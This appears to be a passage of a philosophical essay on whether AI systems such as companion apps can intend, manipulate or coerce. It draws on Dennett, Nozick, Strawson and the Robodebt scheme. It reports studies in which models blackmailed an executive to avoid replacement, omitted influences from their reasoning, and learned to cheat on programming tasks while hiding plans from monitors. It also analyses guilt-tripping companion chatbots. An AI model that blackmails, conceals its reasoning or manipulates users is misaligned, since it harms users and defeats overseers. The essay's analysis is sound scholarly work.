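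### Treating software as if it had aims

Graff says the claim that algorithms have intentions is so controversial that critics of online influence shouldn't rely on it. That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but Graff doesn't argue that the claim is false, and his advice leaves open whether it is true.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view sets a fairly low bar for an AI system to have an intention. One could try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless, or from its program, which is slow. Or one could assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. If the method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then on his view the system really has beliefs and desires, and no further fact hidden inside it could prove otherwise.

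On this view, whether the companion app has an intention depends on the pattern of its messages, not on any single one. Suppose the app pleads with lonely users, jokes with bored ones, hints at a secret to curious ones, and does none of these when the user has already promised to stay. Someone could predict all of this by assuming that the app was trying to prolong the conversation. But if it pleads whenever the word "bed" appears, even with a user who is asking where to buy a bed, then a rule about the word predicts its behaviour better than any aim does.

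Symons and Abumusab doubt that Dennett's idea helps much with chatbots, because common sense is a poor guide to what sort of thing a chatbot is. That is a good reason not to trust first impressions. In the study by Yun and colleagues, a participant thought the companion had a mind of its own when it was actually following the designers' hidden instructions. But a researcher can apply Dennett's method to a thousand controlled conversations rather than rely on a first impression.

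Carroll and colleagues propose something similar for manipulation by AI systems. They say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, so an incentive alone is not enough. They add that this is not a claim about minds or moral status, and that researchers don't agree on what it takes to understand a system in this way.

### Would the app have sent the message anyway?

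Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose roughly that a person who does something intends an outcome if they would not have done it had it made no difference to that outcome.

This rough version fails when someone has two sufficient reasons. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 units to him, and going to jail is worth −200. He puts the chance of jail at 10%, so his expected loss from it is 20. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still gain 50 − 20 = 30 by planting the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still gain 30 by killing Rufus. So on the rough version he intends neither death,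 which is absurd.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. If both people were going to die regardless, the bomb would bring him only an expected loss of 20, and he would not use it. So he intends both deaths. If he cared only about killing Rufus, the smallest set would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

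*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to machine learning. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he could have had the money without the fire. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

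In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender system earns 1 point if a user watches and 0 if she doesn't. It can show her what she likes or addictive videos, which she always watches. If it shows the addictive videos, it intends her to watch, because any other choice would have been just as good if she were certain to watch anyway. But if she falls asleep with the app running, it doesn't intend that viewing time, because what it showed her made no difference. Ward and colleagues think the earlier definition gets this wrong because it also requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible, and the best outcome for this recommender is an unconscious viewer who never switches off.

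#### The test on the farewell case

The same calculation works for the companion app. Suppose the app's reward is the number of extra minutes the woman stays, and a pleading reply earns 20 while a warm goodbye earns 0. The table shows what the warm goodbye would earn if we held one outcome of the pleading reply fixed.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Reward for a warm goodbye if guilt is what keeps her | Reward for a warm goodbye if the reply's closing question is what keeps her |
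|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She stays for 20 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| She feels guilty | 20 | 0 |

In any row where the warm goodbye reaches 20, the app would have no reason to plead, so it intends the outcome in that row. It intends her to stay in either case, but it intends her guilt only if guilt is what keeps her there. Otherwise the guilt is not intended, as with Alice's car.

The answer also depends on what the pleading reply is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both the money and the impression if the alternative is not working, but only the impression if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, if the app could have kept the woman just as long by hinting at a secret, her staying doesn't explain why it pleaded instead of hinting. A neutral goodbye seems the natural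 comparison, because an app with no interest in keeping her would send one.

#### An aim or a habit

The company gives rewards during training, but the table is based on the assumption that the app weighs up rewards as it writes. When the woman says goodnight, the model may instead be pleading out of something more like habit.

Ward and colleagues have a version of their test that looks only at behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put the coin directly in front of it. The program carried on to the end of the level as before. Although it had collected thousands of coins in training, it wasn't trying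 to get the coin. Programs trained with coins in many different places did change course.

A companion app could be like either program. Suppose the woman writes that she is going to bed soon but has kept the next hour free to talk. If the app stops pleading, that is evidence that it pleads in order to keep her. If it pleads just as often, then the pleading is left over from training, and the app has no intention that she stay. Training would still explain why she got the message, so Pepp and her colleagues could call it manipulation, but someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention could not. De Freitas and colleagues tested ordinary goodbyes, so their results can't show which kind of app they studied.

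Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, now several generations old. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin, so it had apparently intended him to get help. In another conversation, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped once he said the word, and continued if he said "apple".

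In Ward and colleagues' most instructive result, the test seems to go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that naming C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the added sentence was meant only to fix the outcome that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also changed something else.

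An experiment on goodbyes could fail in the same way. A user who says she is staying has not really said goodbye, so the app may stop pleading only because nothing has prompted it. Researchers would have to vary the wording widely and include users who say a normal goodbye after making it clear earlier that they will be back in a minute.

Even a clear pass on the behavioural test would be limited evidence that an AI system has intentions, because a thermostat passes too. It wouldn't turn on the heating if the room were certain to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it becomes more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

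### What models write and what happens inside them

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a more direct way to find an aim. Sometimes a model states its aim there explicitly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of email at an invented company, where the models learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose him, and some first reasoned about how to influence him, writing out why the threat was likely to work. But the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence of what a companion app does at bedtime.

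A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time. So even if a companion's reasoning never mentions guilt, the user's likely guilt may have influenced what it wrote. Training can make this worse. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without writing about them. A company that penalised its companion for writing "make her feel guilty" might teach it to leave out those words while still making users feel guilty.

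Readers could also wrongly infer an intention from what a model writes. A model may write "I don't want her to go" because characters in novels think such things, without the sentence having any effect on its reply.

Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found internal activity corresponding to a possible final word, such as "rabbit", before the model had begun the line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line that ended differently. The model seems to have been choosing words to reach a particular ending, which is a modest kind of planning.

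Evidence that a model plans the end of a line doesn't show that it plans how a user will spend her evening. But it suggests how researchers could get more convincing evidence about a companion app than a written confession. They would need to find internal activity that represents the user's guilt or her staying in the conversation, show that this activity comes before the reply, and show that the pleading stops when they suppress it.

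### Why these may not be intentions

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, a person settles on an object at the start. A chatbot may claim to have done the same, but name a lamp at the end and then a teapot if the user regenerates the answer, because it never settled on an object. The companion might likewise plead in one version of its reply and wish the woman sweet dreams in the next, so it would be odd to ask which it really meant.

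This is a good objection to reading an intention into a single reply, but not to the claim that the app has an aim overall. If the company's training has made the pleading character appear far more often than the gentle one, that tendency comes from the app rather than from the character. The woman also isn't in a play, whereas the actor who plays Iago doesn't manipulate the actor who plays Othello because both have read the script.

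Another doubt is whether software has lasting aims. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a video recommender on eight dimensions of agency. It scores highly for pursuing a goal, because training shaped the whole system to increase watch time, but very poorly for reflecting on its goals. It also does nothing until a user prompts it and has no long-term memory on which to base a lasting identity. Crook describes the scores as rough estimates.

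People's intentions usually organise what they do over time. A host who has decided to keep her guest from leaving may open another bottle at nine and hide his coat at ten. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can't carry out a plan across several of them, though it could pursue an aim within one. A companion chatbot that stores notes about its users could pursue an aim for longer.

Crook is less concerned with whether recommenders are really agents than with people's failure to notice when one is working against them. People recognise agents largely by their bodies and unprompted movement, and a feed has neither. Companion apps, by contrast, have names and talk fluently, so users may credit them with more agency than they have.

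The deepest doubt is whether an AI system understands what it is doing. A model can produce a guilt trip without knowing what guilt is like, or perhaps without knowing what anything is. Symons and Abumusab think people on both sides oversimplify the question. Philosophers compare software with an adult human, find that it falls short and deny that it is an agent at all. Some technologists see little difference between the two, as when OpenAI's Sam Altman tweeted that he was a "stochastic parrot" himself, using a dismissive term for language models. Symons and Abumusab prefer to treat agency as coming in different kinds and degrees.

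That seems right, but it leaves open how much agency manipulation requires. On Noggle's 1996 account, the app would need some grasp of when guilt is suitable. Baron requires only an aim and recklessness toward the target. A test like that of Ward and colleagues might one day show that the app has an aim. But recklessness is a lack of concern in someone who could have been concerned, so unless the app is capable of caring about the woman, it can meet only the first condition.

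### An intention would not make it a moral agent

A two-year-old who has learned that crying brings her father back into the room may cry with the intention of bringing him back, and perhaps she is even manipulating him. But she isn't a moral agent, because she can't yet have duties or deserve blame for breaking them. So even if a companion app did intend to make the woman feel guilty, we would need a further argument to show that the app had done anything wrong.

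Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that moral agency doesn't require a mind. On their view, a program is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can adapt its rules to experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. A companion app could well qualify. But Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. People can hold a program accountable by identifying it as the source of some evil and then modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, without implying that it deserves blame. Their "mindless morality" is useful for talking about harmful software, but under it the app has no duty that it could have broken.

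Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She thinks they have a kind of intentionality, because people design them to behave in certain ways, but no intentions of their own. She also thinks it is a mistake to consider them apart from the people who design and use them. Her view fits a cash machine better than the companion app, whose designers never planned the guilt trips, though Johnson could answer that they did plan the reward.

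Carissa Véliz's 2021 objection applies wherever the behaviour came from. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave just as people do but feel nothing. Something that has never felt pain or pleasure, she argues, can't understand what is bad about hurting someone, and so can't be a moral agent. One could object that people with very little empathy still know that cruelty is wrong, and we blame them for it, but those people have at least been hurt themselves. Véliz's argument wouldn't apply to a future system that could feel, so it can't rule out artificial moral agents for ever.

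Suppose the woman tells the app that it is unfair to make her feel guilty for going to sleep, and it apologises and stops. A moral agent would stop because the behaviour was unfair, but the app may have stopped because users give higher ratings to chatbots that apologise. The tests for intention can't distinguish between these explanations, because they only show whether the app's replies depend on her staying. They don't show whether it can treat her complaint as a reason to let her go.

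## Can an automated system coerce anyone?

Most philosophers define coercion as something one agent does to another on purpose. Even so, coercion may seem to require less of a mind than manipulation does. Someone who receives a letter threatening eviction and pays to keep her home is giving in to the prospect of losing it, and it hardly matters to her whether a landlord or a program wrote the letter. Whether software can coerce anyone depends on which parts of the definition require a mind behind the threat and which require only a penalty that people believe in.

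### Nozick's conditions

Most recent philosophers who write about coercion start from an account that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which one party coerces another if and only if six conditions hold. The table applies them to an armed robber.

| Condition | In the robbery | Does it need a mind behind the threat? |
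|---|---|---|
| The coercer aims to keep the target from doing something | He wants her not to keep her wallet | Yes |
| The coercer communicates a claim to her | He speaks to her | Arguably; a printed notice may be enough |
| The claim is that if she does it, the coercer will bring about something that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it | He will shoot her if she keeps the wallet | No, only a conditional penalty |
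| She finds the claim credible | She believes him | No, only hers |
| She does not do it | She hands over the wallet | No |
| Part of her reason is to make the penalty less likely | She wants to avoid being shot | No, only hers |

Only the first condition clearly requires the threat to come from something with a mind, but dropping that condition would make too many things count as coercion. Suppose a faulty vending machine keeps the coins of anyone who presses the button twice, and a sticker on the machine warns customers about this. They believe the sticker and press once to avoid losing their money. Without the first condition, the machine would count as coercing them.

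### Threats and offers

A robber and a shopkeeper both propose to do something you won't like as much if you don't pay. A threat usually differs from an offer in that it would leave you worse off than some baseline if you refuse. Nozick showed how much depends on the choice of baseline. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens to the slave, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen to him.

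Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline, which is how well off a person ought to be. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions. The proposer must indicate that he will make her worse off than this baseline if she refuses, often by violating her rights. He must also leave her no reasonable choice but to give in, so a wrongful but trivial threat doesn't coerce anyone.

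Wertheimer's tests mention a proposer, but we can apply them to an unsigned letter without knowing what anyone was thinking, as long as we know what the recipient is entitled to and what else she could do. However, the tests make it hard to separate coercion from wrongdoing, even though most people would say that the police coerce a violent man when they justifiably threaten to arrest him.

### The power to enforce

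Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects that accounts like Nozick's do little to explain why anyone believes a threat. Suppose Smith will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones gives him $50. If Jones could easily keep the car safe in his garage, we might deny that Smith had coerced him into paying. Our judgment also depends on what Smith would lose by carrying out the threat, whether Jones could retaliate, and whether the police would help.

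Anderson defines coercion as using power over someone to restrict broadly what she can do, typically through force, violence or the threat of either. Prison is a central example, although Nozick's account leaves out direct force. A law against murder is also coercive on Anderson's view, even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway.

Software can control some of this power. Anderson suggests that shutting a person out of banking and credit may be a relatively new form of it, and a program can freeze an account. But he says that his approach and Nozick's both treat coercion as an agent's intentional act, so on his account having enough power doesn't by itself make a program a coercer.

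### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued current and former welfare recipients for supposed overpayments from 2015 until November 2019. Entitlements depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme spread annual income from tax records evenly across the year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earned. She has received what the rules allow. But averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$100. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, the A$500 difference adds up to a debt of A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

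The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme said the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt was "unsound", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Officials had also assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. This assumption could expose the person to a penalty on top of the debt.

By Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 automated notifications a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the government removed people from the process to try to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* puts the total at more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people.

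Amy Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the letters didn't explain how a debt had arisen, and that recipients had to disprove it with old payslips and bank statements. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in July 2023 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

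#### Who chose the demands?

In the scheme's most automated phase, the online phase that began in 2016, no official had to decide that a particular woman should pay A$6,500. The software found a mismatch between two sets of records and applied its rules. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission found these rules "extremely rigid" and said they would stay in place until a person changed them. The 2015 phase was manual and later phases involved more staff, according to BTW Media.

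But people chose the scheme and defended it. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

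#### Did the notices coerce people?

Nozick's first condition requires an aim, and the state's aim was to make recipients repay. It doesn't matter that nobody had the individual woman in mind, or that some officials may have believed the debts were real. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant over rent she has already paid is coercing her even if he has misread his accounts.

A threat to take money from someone who owes nothing clearly meets Wertheimer's first test, because she is entitled to keep the money and losing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be. Whether the threat meets the second test depends on her circumstances. Someone who had kept all her payslips could have contested the debt, but someone whose employer had gone out of business might have had no realistic choice but to pay. The Australian state therefore coerced many of the people it sent notices to.

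The same letter could reach someone who really had been overpaid. On Wertheimer's account, a threat of lawful recovery wouldn't coerce him, because it wouldn't leave him worse off than he ought to be. Anderson could say that the state coerced both people but was justified in only one case. That description seems more natural, since both letters relied on the same power, which neither recipient could ignore.

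The government did use this power in 2017, when it took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). This wasn't coercion on Nozick's account, because a person who gets no warning has no threat to give in to. But it helps explain why others had reason to take the letters seriously.

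Another way automation can make threats more credible is by making them easier to carry out. Carrying out a threat is usually a burden on the threatener, as Anderson points out, and a human official who had to pursue 20,000 people a week would have to let most of them go. A program can pursue them all with almost no human effort, and nobody can talk it out of doing so.

Safeguards can make such a system less coercive as well as fairer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to a review and a plain explanation of how the process works. A review that people can use gives them a reasonable alternative to paying. In September 2026, member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to explain automated decisions and guarantee a right to review. The bill was still before the House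 of Representatives in November, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức TTXVN.

### Automated dismissal

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier for probable fraud and closes his account, and he finds out when he can't log in. This may be a serious injustice, but it is neither coercion nor manipulative pressure, because the closure isn't aimed at getting him to do anything. Similarly, an Australian tool that sets the level of home care for older people harms them without pressuring them to do anything. Tin Tức TTXVN reports that it often underestimates what people need and that staff aren't allowed to correct its results.

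Suppose the platform announces that its software will close the account of any courier who turns down more than one job in five. The platform then coerces every courier who takes an unwanted job to keep his account, if coercion means "threatening to do something bad to someone unless they do what you want". Anderson quotes this common understanding on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians but finds it too crude to be useful, because by the same standard any employer who warns a lazy worker that she may lose her job is coercing her.

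Under Wertheimer's tests, the answer depends on the contract and the courier's alternatives. If the contract promises couriers that they may refuse any job without penalty, closing an account for refusals would leave a courier worse off than he ought to be. If it says from the start that the work requires accepting most jobs, and the terms are otherwise fair, the platform is only holding him to the agreement. To be coerced, he must also have no reasonable alternative. A courier who could switch to one of three rival platforms by the evening has one, while a courier in a town with a single platform and no other work may not.

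Anderson's approach gives a similar result, because he thinks economic threats coerce people when one company, or a few acting together, can cut someone off from something as important as employment. The platform coerces the courier in the one-platform town if it has promised him freedom to refuse. It doesn't coerce the courier who has three good alternatives, though it may still treat him badly.

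### A companion that threatens to leave

The companion in the farewell case doesn't threaten the woman when it says that the hours without her are long. Suppose it says instead, "If you go now, I'll be hurt." This has the form of a threat, but she isn't normally entitled to a companion that is never sad, and she can close the app. Anderson discusses a similar case, in which the owners of a rabbit called Toby said they would kill and cook him unless people sent them $50,000. He denies that the owners coerced anyone who paid, because donors who merely felt affection for the rabbit had no obligation to save him.

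The message is better described as manipulative pressure, and Stephen White's work on emotional blackmail helps explain what is wrong with it. White argues that someone who makes a conditional threat tries to make the target responsible for whether he carries it out. This can be unfair even when he has a right to do what he threatens, because the target shouldn't have to bear that responsibility. A woman who stays up to spare her companion's feelings has taken on such a responsibility. If the app has no feelings to hurt, the message also deceives her.

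"If you go now, I won't be here tomorrow" is closer to coercion. Joel Feinberg measured coercion largely by how much the target dreads the penalty, so on his account this message might coerce a woman who has come to depend on the companion. But dread alone doesn't seem to be enough, because his account also implies that the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone who is terrified of being patted.

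A bluff can coerce someone. Anderson compares bluffers to free riders, because people believe them only when others like them have carried out similar threats. An AI companion that says it will leave but is always there the next morning has no such record behind its threat, unless users know of other companions that did disappear. So its message is usually manipulative pressure combined with deception.

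The answer changes if the app really can delete a year of private notes the woman has stored in it, and shows a message saying it will unless she stays. The notes are hers, so deleting them would leave her worse off than she ought to be, and losing them would be much worse for her than giving up twenty minutes of her evening. If she has no other copy, she has no reasonable choice but to stay. That would be coercion if the company had programmed the threat. Language models have already produced blackmail in simulated tests, so a person needn't have written a threat like this.

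### Perhaps the coercer is whoever set up the penalty

Someone could object that software never coerces anyone, because the coercer is the person or organisation that set up the penalty. This objection is right about Robodebt. Anderson says an official who does only what her role requires isn't coercing anyone herself, though the state may be coercing people through her. Software that applies fixed rules has even less discretion than an official. The courier's case is similar, because the platform chose the limit on refusals.

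But a system might also learn a penalty that nobody chose. Suppose the delivery platform trains its scheduling software to get as many orders delivered as possible. The software learns that couriers who refuse late-night jobs accept more of them after a week of bad shifts, so it starts giving bad shifts to anyone who refuses. No manager wrote this rule, and nobody tells the couriers about it. The couriers talk to each other, work out what is happening and stop refusing late-night jobs.

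The company built the software and may well be to blame for not checking it, but it did not aim to stop anyone from refusing night work. Nozick's first condition therefore fails unless the software itself has that aim. His second condition probably fails too, because nobody told the couriers anything. Wertheimer's tests for the *effects* of a threat can still be met, since the couriers may have a right to refuse and no other job to go to.

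In her account of voluntary choice, Serena Olsaretti says that a person is forced to do something if she does it because she has no acceptable alternative. The couriers can be forced to work at night in this sense without anyone coercing them. Michael Garnett thinks coercion is bad for a person, even when it isn't wrong, because it subjects her will to someone else's. In this case, the couriers' wills aren't subject to anyone else's.

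This leaves out a difference between the couriers and people kept indoors by a storm, who can't end the storm by ignoring it. If all the couriers kept refusing night jobs, bad shifts would no longer get more orders delivered, and software that was still learning would tend to stop assigning them as a penalty. Holding out together can therefore work against a learned penalty, as it sometimes does against a human coercer. One could extend the explanatory condition of Pepp and her colleagues to such cases and call a penalty coercive if it exists because it makes people comply. But that would revise the ordinary concept, and it would have to exclude some harmless penalties that also exist because they work.

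As with the companion company and its logs, the platform would have the missing aim if a manager noticed the pattern and kept the software because of it. From then on, the platform might be coercing the couriers, even if their shifts didn't change.

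## Is being manipulated by a machine morally different from being manipulated by a person?

The couriers who face a learned penalty lose the same shifts whether or not a manager chose it. The same seems true of guilt. If the woman's sister had phoned at bedtime and sighed that nobody ever has time for her, the woman would have lost the same twenty minutes of sleep. Yet people can resent a sister's guilt trip for years, while hardly anyone resents an app. Whether this difference is justified depends on which features of human manipulation are missing when the influence comes from software, and on why those features matter.

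### A friend and an app compared

A difference between people and software can affect the harm to the target, the wrong done to her, or only how likely such harms are and how many people suffer them. An example of the last kind is a city with twice as many drivers, which will probably have more accidents, though no single accident is any worse.

| Feature | A friend who uses guilt | A companion app | What the difference mainly affects |
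|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Years of shared history | Whatever she has typed, plus patterns learned from other users | The harm, and also the wrong if she spoke in confidence |
| Patience | Gets tired or bored | Can plead every night for years | The harm, which builds up |
| Scale | A few people at a time | Millions of people at once | The size of the risk |
| Adjustment to feedback | Learns from a few reactions | Training can use the reactions of all users | The size of the risk |
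| Restraint | Conscience, embarrassment and fatigue | Only what training or rules provide | The size of the risk, and the wrong |
| The target's defences | She can ask what her friend wants | There may be no motive for her to read | The harm, and perhaps the wrong |

Several of these differences are only matters of quantity. Twenty minutes a night adds up to about 120 hours a year, and few friends would keep up a guilt trip for that long. If a million people each lose twenty minutes on the same night, they lose about 38 years in total, though the number of other users doesn't make the woman's own evening any worse. Klenk thinks unintended manipulation may be a much greater threat than people who deliberately use generative AI to manipulate others.

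A machine's lack of a conscience makes manipulation more likely but less wrong. A host may stop sighing when she sees that her friend is close to tears. If she carries on knowing that she is being unfair, her behaviour is worse, whereas an app has no conscience to ignore. In 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models obeyed instructions to cheat for money far more often than human agents did. However, obeying an instruction to cheat isn't the same as manipulating someone unprompted, and developers can also train software to be more restrained than most people are, as Flourish is when users say goodbye.

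The target's defences are harder to classify. People protect themselves from manipulation partly by reading motives. A buyer who knows that a car salesman earns commission takes his praise of the heated seats less seriously. According to Tarsney, this ability rests on three advantages that people lack with AI: an inborn ability to infer what others are thinking, the ability to examine their own minds, and what their culture has learned about human psychology over thousands of years.

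If the woman looks for a motive behind the app's message, she may conclude that it is lonely, because a person who wrote that sentence would be. Asking what the company rewarded would help her more, but nothing in the message suggests that question. Knowing that she is talking to software may not protect her either, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, advice swayed people just as much when they thought a machine had written it. Taking advantage of someone who can't defend herself is normally worse than taking advantage of an equal, which is one reason people particularly dislike tricks aimed at children. This could make manipulation by a machine worse than manipulation by a person, but only if somebody is taking advantage.

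### Why it may be less bad

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, imagines someone stepping on his hand. The pain may be the same whether the person does it accidentally while trying to help him or "in contemptuous disregard of my existence". But Strawson would feel a kind and degree of resentment in the second case that he wouldn't feel in the first. Ill will is therefore an injury in addition to the pain, and when someone is deliberately rude, it may be nearly the whole injury.

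A sister who plays on a woman's guilt shows that she is willing to treat her unfairly to get what she wants. An app that does the same has no such attitude, so it doesn't insult her, but she still suffers the guilt and the lost sleep.

Strawson also distinguishes two ways of calming resentment. Excuses such as "he didn't mean to" and "he was pushed" show that a person hasn't failed to treat us with the goodwill we can demand, but we can still demand it of him. "He's only a child" suggests that we shouldn't make the full demand at all. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, train or avoid someone. If our attitude is wholly objective, he says, we can only pretend to quarrel with them.

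The app is more like the child than like the man who was pushed. "It didn't mean to" is therefore an inadequate excuse for the app, because it implies that the app might mean to next time. If the woman shouts at the app, she is only pretending to quarrel with it.

This argument is right about the app, but someone may still have insulted the woman. Strawson's example of contempt is disregard, which doesn't require wanting to hurt anyone. A man who strides through a crowded campsite without looking down shows disregard for the people there, even if he never notices whose hands he steps on. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its model prolongs them may show its users the same disregard.

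Human manipulators don't always have ill will either. A lonely mother who makes her daughter feel guilty for not visiting usually loves her, and the visit at least comforts the mother. If the app feels nothing, the woman's twenty minutes comfort nobody, so in this respect giving in to the app does less good than giving in to a mother.

Human manipulators may also have an excuse that a successful company lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children often manipulate because they have no equally effective way to get what they want, and that prisoners may do it to fight back against a system that has taken their freedom. A company that wants people to use its app more can improve the app instead of manipulating them.

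### Why it may be just as bad

If manipulation is wrong because it stops people from choosing for their own reasons, a manipulative message from an app seems as objectionable as a manipulative phone call from a sister.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for harm that lies in how someone is influenced. It says that deception always involves a lot of process harm because deception circumvents rational decision-making. "Always" seems too strong, since someone told the wrong train time may still reason well about when to leave. But process harm doesn't depend on who or what did the influencing, so people and software can both cause it.

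Noggle's more recent view also treats the two cases alike. He thinks manipulation is bad because the mistakes it introduces are bad, and a mistake is no less bad when it comes from software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether this captures the feeling that manipulation is a violation. The question matters here because the sister's guilt trip may produce a feeling of violation that the app's doesn't.

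Autonomy may also require freedom from other people's control, not just making good choices. A woman trapped indoors by snow is as unable to go out as a woman whose husband has locked her in, but only the second is under somebody else's control. On this view, a human manipulator takes away something that a malfunction can't. The companion app falls between the two, because nobody at the company chose to use guilt but the longer conversation serves the company's ends.

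### Why it may be worse

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café talking to an old friend, a chatbot that reassured her when she lost her job and never interrupts. Klenk argues that generative AI invites people to experience its output as if a person had produced it, even when they know that no person did. They may tell it more about themselves because it seems sympathetic, patient and nonjudgmental.

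A chatbot can get people to confide in it without earning their trust as a friend would. Friends also usually exchange secrets, so each has something to lose if the other behaves badly. With a chatbot, only the user is vulnerable. If she tells it about her divorce and its replies use that to keep her talking, she has no comparable way to hurt it or make it ashamed.

It is also harder to know how to react to manipulation by a machine. Jongepier and Klenk point out that when a person manipulates us, we typically know who did it and roughly which emotions are appropriate. In *Othello*, Emilia exposes her husband Iago's manipulation, but few people online have someone to do this for them. Jongepier and Klenk think the typical reaction to online manipulation is confusion, powerlessness or indifference. This matters because anger, by contrast, often leads people to complain or stop using a product.

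The woman can complain to her sister, who may apologise. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness means admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and giving up that attitude. An app can generate an apology, but it has no attitude to give up, and it may send the same plea the next night.

But unlike a sister, the company could stop the pleading for all of its users at once by retraining the model. The objection that there is nobody to appeal to is therefore an objection to companies that ignore complaints, and it would apply much less to an app whose maker acted on them.

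### A stricter standard for AI

People put up with a lot of mild deception. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident that they will find her client innocent, even if she isn't. A car company advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks society can manage this because people expect it and adjust for it. People are also similar enough in intelligence and eloquence to limit how far anyone can exploit others by such subtle means. For example, cheating someone out of their life savings is much easier with outright lies than with carefully selected truths.

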